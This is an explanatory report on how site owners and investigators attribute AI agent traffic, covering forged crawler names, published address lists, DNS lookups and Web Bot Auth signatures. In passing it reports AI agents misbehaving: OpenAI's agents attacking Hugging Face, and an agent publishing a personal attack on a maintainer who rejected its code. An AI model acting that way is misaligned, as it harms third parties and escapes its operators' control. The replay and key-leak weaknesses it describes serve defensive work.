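# Telling AI developers' own agents from other operators' agents and from human imitators

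## Whose agent it is: the possible answers and the available evidence

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening web pages, filling in forms or posting text. Companies and private individuals run a large and growing number of agents on the open web. DataDome, a firm that detects automated traffic, counted nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents across its network in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the previous quarter, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). DataDome used "agent" broadly enough to include crawlers, which are programs that gather pages in bulk, and two of Meta's crawlers made about half of the requests.

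Attribution is a reasoned judgement, with a stated degree of confidence, about which operator is behind such activity. The operator is whoever runs the agent and sets its task. The developer, the company that trained the model, may also be the operator but often is not. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) formally define the problem as determining who deployed an agent, given an interaction it produced. They concede that human attackers create the same difficulty, and that investigators can already solve single cases by combining platform records, network logs, financial trails and legal process. They worry about volume, because each case takes its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

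### One visit, five possible operators

Suppose the owner of a small online shop sees in the site's records that a visitor opened the sign-in page and two product pages within a few seconds. The visitor gave its name as ChatGPT-User, the name that OpenAI's ChatGPT uses when it fetches a page on request. At least five kinds of operator could have sent it.

- OpenAI may be running the agent itself, for training, testing or its own work. This is an internal agent. OpenAI confirmed one such case in September 2026, when it acknowledged that its agents had written to several internet sites, as Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reported.
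- A customer may be running it: a subscriber who wants prices compared, say, or a company that has built a product on OpenAI's programming interface. Customer agents on one model can look very different from each other. Staufer et al. (2026), in *2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents and found that most developers other than the leading laboratories and the Chinese companies rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models.
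- Somebody may have downloaded an open model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and be running an agent on private machines under ChatGPT's name. No model company then holds any record of the session.
- An unrelated bot may have borrowed the name. In one week of October 2026 an online marketplace took 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. Every one went for the sign-in page and every one failed, because attackers were trying out stolen passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026).
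- A person may be imitating an agent by hand. On Moltbook, a discussion site meant for agents that people build with the open-source framework OpenClaw, anyone could open an account and pose as a bot, as security researchers explained in iAfrica's *AI Experts Don’t Think OpenClaw Is All That Exciting*.

### Four questions that people run together

Identifying whose agent a visitor is involves several questions: whether the visitor is automated, which model drives it, which company's machines it runs on, and who set the task. Answering one of these questions seldom answers the next. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) draws a similar distinction between who or what is acting and on whose behalf it acts.

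In September 2026, the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent, a large telecom carrier received traffic that signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while identifying itself as an ordinary desktop browser. When a new version of that browser came out, the carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the share of this traffic using it went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours. Help Net Security describes this as the kind of jump that occurs when one operator updates a fleet of cloud browsers. The jump is good evidence that the traffic was automated and centrally managed. It doesn't show which model chose the clicks, and the bills presumably belonged to thousands of different people, each with their own task.

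Identifying the machine that sent a request does not identify the user who gave the instruction either. Meta's personal agent, Muse, works inside a dedicated virtual machine in the cloud, and 99.3% of its requests in DataDome's sample came from cloud and delivery-network infrastructure. A site owner who traces such a request will find a data centre, not the user's location.

Even a well-known agent can have an unknown operator. An agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its name, account and OpenClaw framework were all public, but The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts that the operator came forward only later, and anonymously. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so the agent could not be attributed to a single model, and no provider had the whole record.

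Cloudflare, whose network sits between visitors and a very large number of websites, makes part of this distinction in its directory of bots. Since 1 July 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, every verified bot has carried one of two labels. "Direct" means a single operator runs the bot, usually on its own infrastructure, and only that operator can send requests as that bot. "Intermediary" means one company runs the software, but a wide range of end users start its actions. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and the access as Intermediary.

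Proof that a request comes from ChatGPT agent shows that OpenAI's service sent it, but not who asked for it. Cloudflare calls this transitive trust, meaning that a site may trust OpenAI without trusting everyone who types instructions into its product. The company is experimenting with passing along some information about the end user. Until sites receive that information, the question of who asked, the hardest of the four, remains open.

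### What a request contains

To fetch a page, a browser or any other program (the client) sends the website's server a short message that names the page it wants. Further lines, called headers, carry extra information. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts what the server sees by where it comes from. The client cannot avoid revealing an internet address, and it usually sets up an encrypted connection, whose technical details vary from one piece of software to another. It volunteers other things, such as login credentials and the user-agent string, the name it gives itself. The server adds its own observations, such as the time. Most servers write some of this into a log, one line per request. An invented line might read:

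`198.51.100.23   14 Oct 2026 09:12:44   GET /sign-in   200   "ChatGPT-User/1.0"`

The fields, from left to right, are the address, the time, the page the client asked for, the server's code for a successful reply, and the user-agent string. The line does not identify the end user or show what happened to the page after the server sent it.

The user-agent string is the weakest evidence, because the client's owner can set it to anything. In the summer of 2026, the security firm GreyNoise saw six crawler names belonging to four AI companies come from the same 824 addresses, and the client software had the same technical traits under each name. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (2026) quotes the firm's researchers on such names: "Nothing in the request itself proves any of it is true."

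An internet address is harder to fake, because the server's reply has to reach it. Addresses come in blocks, and a public registry lists the organisation that holds each block. That organisation is often a cloud company that rents out the machine behind the address, and it may rent to a different customer the next week. Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) similarly notes that several services may share an address range and that ranges change over time.

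Cryptographic signatures are firmer evidence. A signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, a match shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly that message. Several companies now sign their agents' requests this way. The signature identifies the key's holder, which for an intermediary service is the company, not its customer.

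### What four observers can see

The evidence for an attribution lies in different hands, and no observer has all of it.

| Observer | Requests and addresses | Same visitor on other sites | Model calls and account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Yes, for one site | No | No |
| Content delivery network | Yes, for its customers' sites | Yes, among those sites | No |
| Outside researcher | Only where a site publishes them | Only on public pages | No |
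| Developer | Only when its own machines make the request | Only what passes through the model | Yes, for models it serves |

A content delivery network is a company, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, that passes on traffic for many websites, so it can detect patterns that the owner of one site could miss. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* describes a day on which about 6.3 million requests used false AI names and probed for private files. Roughly 1,600 addresses sent 94% of them and reached more than 100,000 sites. That averages fewer than 60 requests per site, which an individual owner could easily dismiss as background noise. Fastly could see that most of these addresses rotated through the same dozen AI names and used the same list of 96 file names.

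Outside researchers usually have the least evidence. For example, collusion.wiki studied agents' posts on a German wiki without access to the reasoning that OpenAI's systems recorded.

A developer that serves its own model can log the input and output of each model call, along with the time, session and account, according to Chocron and colleagues. In an independent assessment of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators from Redwood Research were able to count roughly 1,200 agents that had been messaging each other and more than 70,000 messages and files. But when a customer runs the agent elsewhere, the developer does not see the agent's tools or its actions on other people's sites. If another company serves the model, that company has the logs.

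A developer may also hold the right record without knowing that anyone is looking for it. In the Hugging Face case, Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the attribution came when the two investigations were connected.

### Weighing an answer against its rivals

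Because the evidence is so scattered, attribution nearly always means comparing possible answers. An observation favors one answer over a rival to the extent that it is more likely under that answer. A competent impostor is about as likely as ChatGPT to use the name ChatGPT-User, so the name does little to distinguish them. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods gives the updated odds. The prior odds depend on the base rate, which is how common each kind of visitor is on that site.

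Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake* provides real figures for a base rate. The owner of a newly launched site compared the addresses of 33 supposed AI assistant visits with the lists that AI companies publish, and found that six were genuine. Suppose another visitor reads one article and leaves, as 90% of genuine assistants and 30% of impostors do (both percentages are invented).

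Before taking the evidence into account, the odds are 6 genuine to 27 false, an 18% chance that the visit is genuine. Multiplying the 6 by 0.9 and the 27 by 0.3 changes the odds to 5.4 to 8.1, a 40% chance.

The observed behaviour is three times as likely from a genuine visit as from a false one, but this visit is still more likely to be false because most such visits to this site are. On a site where four in five such visits were genuine, the same behaviour would raise the chance to about 92%. Fastly reports that most AI bot traffic on its network is what it appears to be, but a site owner who assumes the same rate applies to their own site can badly misjudge whether a visit is genuine.

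Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only when the observations are independent. A scanner's operator sets its name to ClaudeBot once, so ten thousand requests under that name are no stronger evidence of who runs the scanner than one request.

The maintainer whom MJ Rathbun attacked published a rare set of probabilities for the possible answers. The Shamblog gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person posed as an agent. The evidence included a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, which counts heavily against a lone human at a keyboard but barely helps to distinguish the other two answers, because an agent under orders could have kept the same hours. The operator's denial is also weak evidence, since a guilty operator would probably have issued one too. The percentages are one person's judgement,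 made without the agent's activity logs, but they let readers see which answer a new fact would make more or less likely.

### What a wrong answer costs

A site that admits visitors based on the names they give would have let in the 414,210 password attempts, but a site that blocks all automated visitors loses business. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits across five industries in October 2026, 85% were for reading pages or comparing products, and about one in seven went on to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. The telecom carrier let its disguised visitors continue under monitoring, after more than 270,000 of their transactions had scored as automated but not malicious.

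A company can be penalized for traffic before the dispute over whose traffic it was is settled. In 2025, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day, sent under an ordinary browser's name, to the AI search company Perplexity. Cloudflare removed Perplexity's bots from its verified list, as TechRadar's *Perplexity accused of breaking a major online AI scraping rule* reported. Perplexity answered that the traffic came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service with many customers, and that its own share was under 45,000 requests a day, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. The two figures differ by a factor of more than sixty. Cloudflare had also tested Perplexity directly by setting up undiscoverable websites that barred crawlers, which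 Perplexity then tried to reach through undeclared crawlers. The test is strong evidence that some of the hidden traffic was Perplexity's, but much weaker evidence of how much.

The public can be misled about what AI systems do by themselves. Posts on Moltbook in which agents seemed to demand privacy drew wide attention, but researchers later concluded that people were probably behind them. Suspecting a hoax too readily would also do harm. OpenAI chose not to disclose what its agents did on the German wiki, and readers learned of it because outsiders identified the agents as OpenAI's.

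## Checking a declared name against published addresses

A site owner can check whether a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User came from OpenAI by comparing the visitor's internet address with the ones OpenAI publishes. The large AI companies publish the names their automated clients use, and most also publish the addresses those clients send from. An address is much harder to fake than a name, so a name with a matching address is much stronger evidence than a name alone.

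### The procedure

The check starts with the user-agent string in the server's log. The string for OAI-SearchBot, an OpenAI crawler, for example, begins like Chrome's on a Mac and gives the bot's name only near the end. Searching for the name is safer than searching for the whole string, because OpenAI warns that version numbers may change. Its documentation listed GPTBot as version 1.3 in May 2026 and 1.4 by July.

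The next source to check is the company's current documentation, which is more reliable than third-party accounts. Anthropic now publishes a list of addresses and states that a crawler using one of them comes from Anthropic. Two published accounts are therefore out of date. Radware's *The AI Identity Dilemma* calls Anthropic the weakest link among AI companies because it published no addresses for its crawler, ClaudeBot. PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* reported that site owners had no reliable way to confirm a ClaudeBot visit.

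The site owner then compares the visitor's address with the published range. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Posing as AI Crawlers* gives ClaudeBot's range as 216.73.216.0/22. The "/22" means that the first 22 of the address's 32 bits are fixed. The other ten can take any value, so the range holds 2¹⁰ = 1,024 addresses, from 216.73.216.0 to 216.73.219.255. A visit under ClaudeBot's name from 216.73.218.40 would therefore pass the check, while one from 216.73.220.40 would fail.

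The comparison must use the visitor's own address. When a content delivery network passes on a request, the site's server sees the network's address on the connection and must look for the visitor's address in a header that the network adds. A site owner who checks the network's address instead will mistake every genuine crawler for an impostor. In *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, Willison (2025) printed a request that had passed through Cloudflare, and its forwarding header held two addresses. A client can also write a false address into such a header, so the server should trust the header only when the network has set it.

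Some companies support one more test, which uses the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses. A reverse lookup starts from an address and returns the name on record for it. A forward lookup starts from the name and returns the address. Google gives this example for its search crawler, Googlebot:

`66.249.66.1 → crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com → 66.249.66.1`

Both lookups are necessary because whoever controls an address also controls its reverse record, and a forger could make that record read "googlebot.com". Only Google can decide which addresses the names under googlebot.com lead to, so the forward lookup will not return the forger's address. The name must also end in the company's domain, since anyone who owns example.net can create the name googlebot.com.example.net.

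Willison ran a reverse lookup on a visitor that called itself YandexBot, the crawler of the Russian search engine Yandex. The lookup returned a name ending in spider.yandex.com, which Willison took as confirmation. The visitor very probably was Yandex, but without a forward lookup, the record could have been faked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawler documentation lists addresses but no hostnames, so verifying their crawlers requires checking the visitor's address against those lists.

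### Names and address lists

AI companies run automated clients for three main purposes. Training crawlers gather pages that may be used to train a model, search crawlers build the index from which an AI product picks its sources, and user-triggered fetchers open a page when someone asks for it. The table follows the companies' own documentation, except that Perplexity's categories come from Cloudflare's *Bot reference* and its address lists from GreyNoise.

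| Company | Training crawler | Search crawler | User-triggered fetcher | Published addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | A list for each name |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | One list for its crawlers |
| Google | No separate name | Googlebot | Google-Agent, Google-NotebookLM and others | Several lists, by type of client |
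| Perplexity | None | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | A list for each name |

Google has no training crawler, and some forgers have given themselves away by using the name Google-Extended, which looks like the name of one. Publishers write that name in robots.txt, the file in which a site tells automated visitors what they may fetch, to opt out of AI training. Google sends no requests under it, so a visitor called Google-Extended is false whatever its address. Perplexity has no training crawler either. It says this is because it does not build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which AI products run.

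OpenAI also runs OAI-AdsBot, which opens the pages that advertisers submit for ads on ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal noted that OpenAI first documented this bot without an address list, so site owners could check only its name. OpenAI had added a list by July 2026. Radware found that xAI published no address range for the crawler for its chatbot Grok, although that entry may be outdated, like Radware's entry on Anthropic. If a company publishes no range, an unfamiliar address is not evidence that a visitor claiming to be its crawler is an imitator.

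Even a good address list may not separate one company's crawlers from each other. Some address blocks appear in OpenAI's lists for both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, according to TrustMyIP's *GPTBot Verifier*. An address in a shared block points to OpenAI, but the site owner still needs the declared name to tell a training crawler from a search crawler. Even the name may not show how OpenAI will use the page, because OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both purposes on sites that allow both bots.

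### When the name and the address agree

A match is strong evidence that the named company's machines sent the request. Whether that company is also the operator depends on the name. GPTBot and ClaudeBot collect material for their developers' own models, so the developer is the operator behind a confirmed visit from either one. With ChatGPT-User, Claude-User or Google-Agent, the developer's machine sent the request, but someone else asked for it.

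A successful check is easy to misread as identifying the customer behind an agent. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, which covers the connections that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex make to outside services, says that a matching address identifies a network that OpenAI operates, "not a specific user or workspace". Anthropic's *Network requirements* says that one outbound range serves several of its services and that no organisation can have an address of its own. An agent comparing prices on a site for one customer and an agent flooding the same site with requests for another can therefore connect from the same range.

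Agents that outside companies build on Claude can also use Anthropic's addresses. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists the ranges that its services use when a customer's agent calls a tool on somebody else's server. The Chinese version, Anthropic's *IP 地址*, adds that web searches and page fetches come from Anthropic's addresses even when customers use Anthropic's platform through Amazon's cloud. A site owner who traces such a visit correctly will therefore identify Anthropic, although Anthropic neither chose the site nor set the task.

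Google publishes one list for user-triggered fetchers that it controls and another for those that belong to its cloud customers, such as a website that retrieves a news feed when a reader asks for it. Google's own fetchers have hostnames ending in google.com, and the customers' end in gae.googleusercontent.com. Google's lookup instructions accept both domains as valid because both kinds of request come from Google's machines. A valid result alone therefore doesn't show whether Google or a customer controls the fetcher.

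Confirming a visitor's identity also doesn't explain why it came. Willison set up a new page and asked ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates a browser, to open it. About a minute later, Bingbot, Microsoft's search crawler, visited the page, and YandexBot visited a second test page. Microsoft's verification tool confirmed the Bingbot address. A Cloudflare feature that alerts search engines when a site's content changes had triggered the visits. Willison had forgotten switching it on, and wrongly concluded, and said publicly, that ChatGPT was leaking web addresses to search engines.

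### A known name from an unlisted address

When a visitor uses a name that has a published address range but connects from outside that range, forgery is the most likely explanation. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, GreyNoise saw 824 addresses using six AI crawler names that belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. It compared the addresses with every list those companies publish and found no matches.

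GreyNoise had a control for this result of zero. In the same weeks, thousands of other sessions under ClaudeBot's name did come from Anthropic's published addresses, which shows that the lists could be used to identify the real crawler. The name alone was not enough, because the forgers had copied Anthropic's string character for character.

The two groups also behaved differently. Anthropic's crawler requested robots.txt more often than anything else, in 12% of its requests, and never requested a password file. The visitors using the six forged names never requested robots.txt. They tried to get .env files, where applications keep database passwords and access keys, and other stored secrets. A site could have detected some of the forgeries without checking an address. GreyNoise counted 263,849 sessions under the name Google-Extended, which no real crawler sends, and the same software used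 two Amazon names in strings that Amazon does not document.

Blocking the network behind the scanners would have achieved little, because the 824 addresses were spread across 795 separate blocks of 256. As well as using AI names, the same client software posed as ordinary browsers, which accounted for most of the more than 1,500 user-agent strings it used over 90 days.

GreyNoise's findings prompted Fastly's one-day count of false AI names on 23 September 2026. Fastly checks whether an address belongs to the company that the visitor names, and it counted only requests that failed this check and also tried to open private files. It found 6.3 million such requests from nearly 10,200 addresses. The busiest 1,600 addresses sent 94% of the requests, an average of about 3,700 each, and nearly all of their traffic came from a single public cloud provider. The remaining 8,600 averaged about 44 each,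 and most used only one AI name.

Attackers sent around 500,000 requests under each of the ten most-copied names, which belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity, the search company DuckDuckGo and the public web archive Common Crawl. The even spread suggests that the attackers were working through a list of names that sites tend to trust, rather than singling out one company to imitate. Fastly's total understates impersonation because it leaves out impostors who only read ordinary pages.

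An impostor can also use the name of a consumer's assistant. Cequence, a security company, described an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits under such a name in one October week, all of them failed sign-ins. According to Help Net Security, that was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week. Real shoppers' agents would sometimes have signed in successfully or looked at a product, so a week of only failed sign-ins is strong evidence of abuse even before anyone compares addresses.

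Between 16 May and 15 November 2026, Cequence blocked 37,917 visits in which bots used AI agents' names while searching for secrets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. The daily number rose from fewer than 30 in May to about 1,450 in mid-October. These probes made up 63% of all visits under the names of Perplexity's agents. Cequence cautioned that this does not show Perplexity was behind them, since any bot can use the name.

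The Perplexity figure is a poor basis for an accusation, because a failed address check tends to clear the company named in the request and does not identify the sender. GreyNoise did not name anyone, even though it had 824 addresses and a detailed description of the client software.

### Lists that are out of date

A mismatch can also mean that the list is wrong. In the summer of 2026 a member of OpenAI's developer forum, msandersfresha (2026), in *[bug] unpublished IP addresses*, reported connections from seven addresses that were missing from OpenAI's list for ChatGPT connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI had last updated the list on 24 June. Another member posted eleven unlisted ranges. OpenAI issued a new file on 8 July that covered all of them. Until then, a site that applied the list strictly would have rejected genuine traffic.

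In its reply, OpenAI described the address ranges as "best effort" and recommended mutual TLS instead, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. That suits a company that has set up a connection with ChatGPT, but it doesn't help the owner of a public site identify an unfamiliar visitor in the log.

An earlier complaint on the same forum, *OpenAI's Undocumented IP Changes Are Breaking GPT Actions* (2025), describes disputed traffic from an address near a listed block but outside it. The traffic came from 172.213.21.118, while the list contained 172.213.21.0/28, which covers only the addresses ending in 0 to 15.

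Accepting addresses close to a listed range would admit careful forgers as well as new OpenAI servers that aren't listed yet. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, found that about 16.7% of the ChatGPT-User traffic in its 2025 data was false. It reported that skilled impostors choose addresses next to the official ranges and on the same cloud network.

The visitor's behaviour can help to distinguish a genuine crawler on an unlisted address from an impostor. Fastly's suggested rule blocks a request only if it uses an AI company's name, fails the address check and is for a private file. This rule would let the genuine crawler keep reading articles but block the scanners in Fastly's count. Fetching the list again a few days later may also settle the question, as it did for the connectors.

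A site that relies on an old list can also accept impostors. Anthropic names five addresses it no longer uses and tells customers to remove them from their firewall rules. If someone else later takes over one of those addresses, a site that still trusts it will accept their traffic as Anthropic's. An investigator checking a visit from March needs the list as it stood in March, which is available only if somebody kept a copy. OpenAI's files for connectors and Codex include a creation time, which makes saved copies easy to sort by date.

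### A listed address without the name

Sometimes a visitor's address is on a company's list, but the visitor gives a different or generic name. The visitor is most likely one of the company's less familiar products. For example, the connector traffic in the forum dispute called itself openai-mcp, a name that does not appear in OpenAI's crawler documentation. When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, it connects to services such as the code-hosting site GitHub from its own address range. The list that contains the address can therefore point to a product even when the name does not, though any of that product's users may have assigned the task.

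The published list must cover only addresses used by the company's own client software, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out computers on a vast scale. The security site ai.rud.is (2026) described a scanner that ran over six days from six addresses, all belonging to machines rented from Google in Asia, Europe and the United States. In each run, it used between 43 and 473 false user-agent strings, Google-Extended among them, while looking for stored keys. A registry lookup on any of those addresses would have listed Google as the holder. An investigator who relied on the lookup and the declared name could have blamed Google for the scan.

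A match on Google's general list of addresses shows that a request came from Google's network, but not who wrote the program that sent it. Google directs site owners to this list for requests that do not come from its crawlers, such as those from Apps Script, a service on which anyone can run small programs.

This group might also include internal agents. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's crawler documentation gives a name or an address range for agents that the company runs to train or test its models. If such an agent used the same range as customers' agents, a site owner would recognize the address but could not tell whether the agent was internal or a customer's.

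### No match for either

Most visitors neither declare an AI company's name nor come from an AI company's published addresses. Centinel Analytica's *Is that request really Googlebot?* calls this the normal result, since most internet addresses don't belong to companies that run crawlers. This group includes nearly all human visitors, as well as agents that run on private machines or present themselves as ordinary browsers.

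Checking only names and published addresses can miss a leading developer's own products. The ChatGPT agent that Willison tested gave its name as Chrome on a Mac, and only a cryptographic signature in the headers linked it to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* tells site owners to recognise a newer browsing product by its signature too, and gives no address range for it. Finding no match is therefore very weak evidence that a developer's internal agents were not involved, because an agent run from a rented machine under a browser's name would not match either.

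## Verifying a signed request

In Willison's test, the signature that linked ChatGPT agent's visit to OpenAI followed Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard for signing automated clients' requests. DataDome found that the agent, unlike OpenAI's crawlers, had no identifiable IP addresses and no hostname that a site could check, so its address would have been little help in identifying it.

Web Bot Auth builds on RFC 9421, a general standard from February 2024 for signing HTTP messages and checking the signatures. HTTP is the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate. Web Bot Auth adds rules about what a bot must sign and where a site can find the bot's key. The rules described here come from *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core technical standards.

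### The key directory and the three headers

An operator lists its public key in a key directory, a short file whose default path on every operator's site is `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. A website that has never dealt with the operator can therefore find the file from the domain name alone. OpenAI keeps its directory on chatgpt.com.

Each signed request then carries three extra headers. The first, Signature-Agent, points to the site with the key directory, which in Willison's log was chatgpt.com. The second, Signature-Input, lists in brackets the parts of the request that the signature covers, followed by details of the signature. With the long codes shortened, its value was:

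```
sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent");
    created=1754340838;keyid="otMqcjr1...";expires=1754344438;
    nonce="_8jbGwfL...";tag="web-bot-auth";alg="ed25519"
```

The third header, Signature, holds the signature itself, a long string that here begins with `1AxfqHoc`.

| Item | Value in this request | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `@authority` | simonwillison.net | The host that the request is for |
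| `@method` | GET | The kind of request, here one to read a page |
| `@path` | /test-url-context | The page |
| `signature-agent` | chatgpt.com | The site with the key directory |
| `created` | 4 August 2025, 20:53:58 UTC | When the client signed |
| `expires` | 21:53:58 UTC the same day | When the signature lapses |
| `keyid` | otMqcjr1... | A code computed from the public key, used to find that key in the directory |
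| `nonce` | _8jbGwfL... | A random value meant for one use |
| `tag` | web-bot-auth | The purpose of the signature |

The remaining item, `alg`, names the signing algorithm. Meunier and Major require every signature to cover the host (or the full web address) and the Signature-Agent value, and to include the two times, the key identifier and the tag. A signature may also cover the method and the path, and include a nonce.

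### From signing to checking

Before sending the request, OpenAI's software wrote out the covered parts as a block of text, in the order that Signature-Input lists them. Reconstructed from Willison's log, the block begins:

```
"@authority": simonwillison.net
"@method": GET
"@path": /test-url-context
"signature-agent": "https://chatgpt.com"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "@method" "@path" ...);created=1754340838;...
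```

The last line repeats the contents of Signature-Input, so nobody can extend the expiry time without invalidating the signature. The software computed the signature from this block of text and the private key, then sent the request with the three headers but without the block itself. Willison's hosting company logged the request about two seconds after the creation time.

A server that wants to check the request goes through these steps:

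1. It reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches the key directory from chatgpt.com, or uses a saved copy.
2. It picks out the public key that matches the key identifier.
3. It rebuilds the block of text from the request that actually arrived, with its own host name in the first line.
4. It tests the signature against that text and that key.
5. It confirms that the tag is right and that the signature has not expired.

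A genuine signature fails if the text the checker rebuilds differs at all from the original. SeatGeek, a ticket marketplace that wrote its own checker for ChatGPT agent, described several mistakes that cause this: including anything after a question mark in the web address as part of the path, adding a second pair of quotation marks to the Signature-Agent value, and assuming an order for the parts instead of taking it from the request. If a newly installed checker rejects all of ChatGPT's traffic, a fault in the checker is therefore a more likely cause than forged requests.

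### Altered, expired and copied requests

Suppose somebody obtains the complete signed request and sends it again, with or without changes. The outcome depends on which parts the signature covers.

| What is different | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The request goes to another host | Fails, because the other server puts its own name in the first line |
| The request asks for another page on the same host | Fails here, but would pass if the signer had left out the path |
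| The request arrives after 21:53:58 | The signature still matches the text, but the server should reject it as expired |
| The user-agent string | Passes, because the signature does not cover it |
| Nothing, and the hour is not up | Passes, unless the server keeps a record of nonces |

Tying the signature to the host prevents the most obvious abuse, in which a dishonest site that receives a visit from ChatGPT agent forwards the same headers to a bank to pose as ChatGPT.

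Repeating a request to the same host, known as a replay, is harder to stop. Encryption hides the headers in transit, but the site, its content delivery network and anyone who can read detailed logs can see them. A server can refuse any nonce it has already received, but it must then store every recent nonce and, on a large site, share the list between many machines. Meunier and Major let each site decide whether to do this. They recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and OpenAI's last one hour, which leaves less time for a replay.

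In October 2025, Patton (2025) of Cloudflare told another IETF group that he and a colleague, Jonathan Hoyland, were concerned that RFC 9421 might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy sent over a different connection would fail verification. The September 2026 draft does not require this.

The signature may also leave out the data that a request delivers, such as the contents of an order form. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows a POST, the kind of request that submits data, which OpenAI's agent made on 1 August 2025. Its signature covered the same four parts as the one in Willison's log. Checking it would have confirmed who sent a POST to that page, but not that the submitted data was unaltered. A signer can cover the data too by adding a digest,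 a short code that changes if the data does, and signing that as well.

If chatgpt.com is briefly unreachable and a server has no saved key for it, the server cannot tell a genuine signature from a false one. Meunier and Major recommend recording such requests as unverified, separately from those whose signatures fail. They also require sites to look up a key by both its identifier and the domain that published it. Otherwise, a site that had saved a stranger's key during an earlier visit could accept a request that named chatgpt.com but carried the stranger's signature.

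A stolen private key is a more serious problem, since the thief's signatures pass every check. The draft has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can remove it from the directory, but sites will keep accepting it until their saved copies of the directory expire, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example. Operators can also leak a key by accident. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, the documentation for a tool that inspects websites, lists checks for directories that expose a private key or use one of the example keys from RFC 9421. The standard includes the private keys for those examples, so anyone could sign with them.

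### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key for a public key on the named site signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

A valid signature from a well-known domain is still strong evidence of who signed the request. OpenAI controls chatgpt.com, so if a request verifies against that domain's key, OpenAI's systems signed it for that visit, unless somebody has stolen the key or replayed an earlier request.

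A valid signature from an unfamiliar domain establishes much less. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key and sign requests, so a password-guessing bot can pass the check as easily as a shopping assistant. The site learns only that the same party has come back, which lets it block that party or keep a record of its conduct. An operator with a bad record can abandon the domain and start again under another.

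Even a trusted signature may cover several products. OpenAI also signs requests from its newer cloud browser under chatgpt.com, and Akamai, HUMAN Security and Vercel recognise that traffic under their existing entry for ChatGPT agent. Traffic labelled "ChatGPT agent" in their dashboards may therefore come from a different OpenAI product.

The signed request also doesn't identify the customer. The same key identifier appears in Willison's log, in Castle's log from three days earlier, and in SeatGeek's published code. Three unrelated sites can therefore connect their visits to one company, but they have no reason to think the visits came from one user.

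Platforms that rent out browsers put another company between the site and the customer. When a request comes through Browserbase, one such platform, a Web Bot Auth signature confirms that Browserbase's service handled it. Browserbase announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, but the signature can't establish those intentions by itself, so the site must decide how far it trusts Browserbase to choose and police its customers. In the dispute over Perplexity's hidden crawling, a Browserbase signature would have confirmed which requests came through Browserbase, but not how many of them were Perplexity's.

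A request can carry more than one signature. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, a person's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which signs it again before sending it to a site. The site can then identify both services. The second signature records that the browser forwarded a request carrying the first, but it doesn't prove that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

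The same limit applies to internal agents. If a developer signed an internal agent's requests with the key it uses for customers' agents, a site could attribute both to the developer but could not tell them apart. The draft advises operators to use different keys and directories for agents they want to distinguish. A developer could therefore publish one key for its products and another for its training and testing, and a site owner would then know which kind had visited. This works only if the developer chooses to do it and the internal agent sends its requests through software that signs them.

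### From one engineer's draft to a working group's

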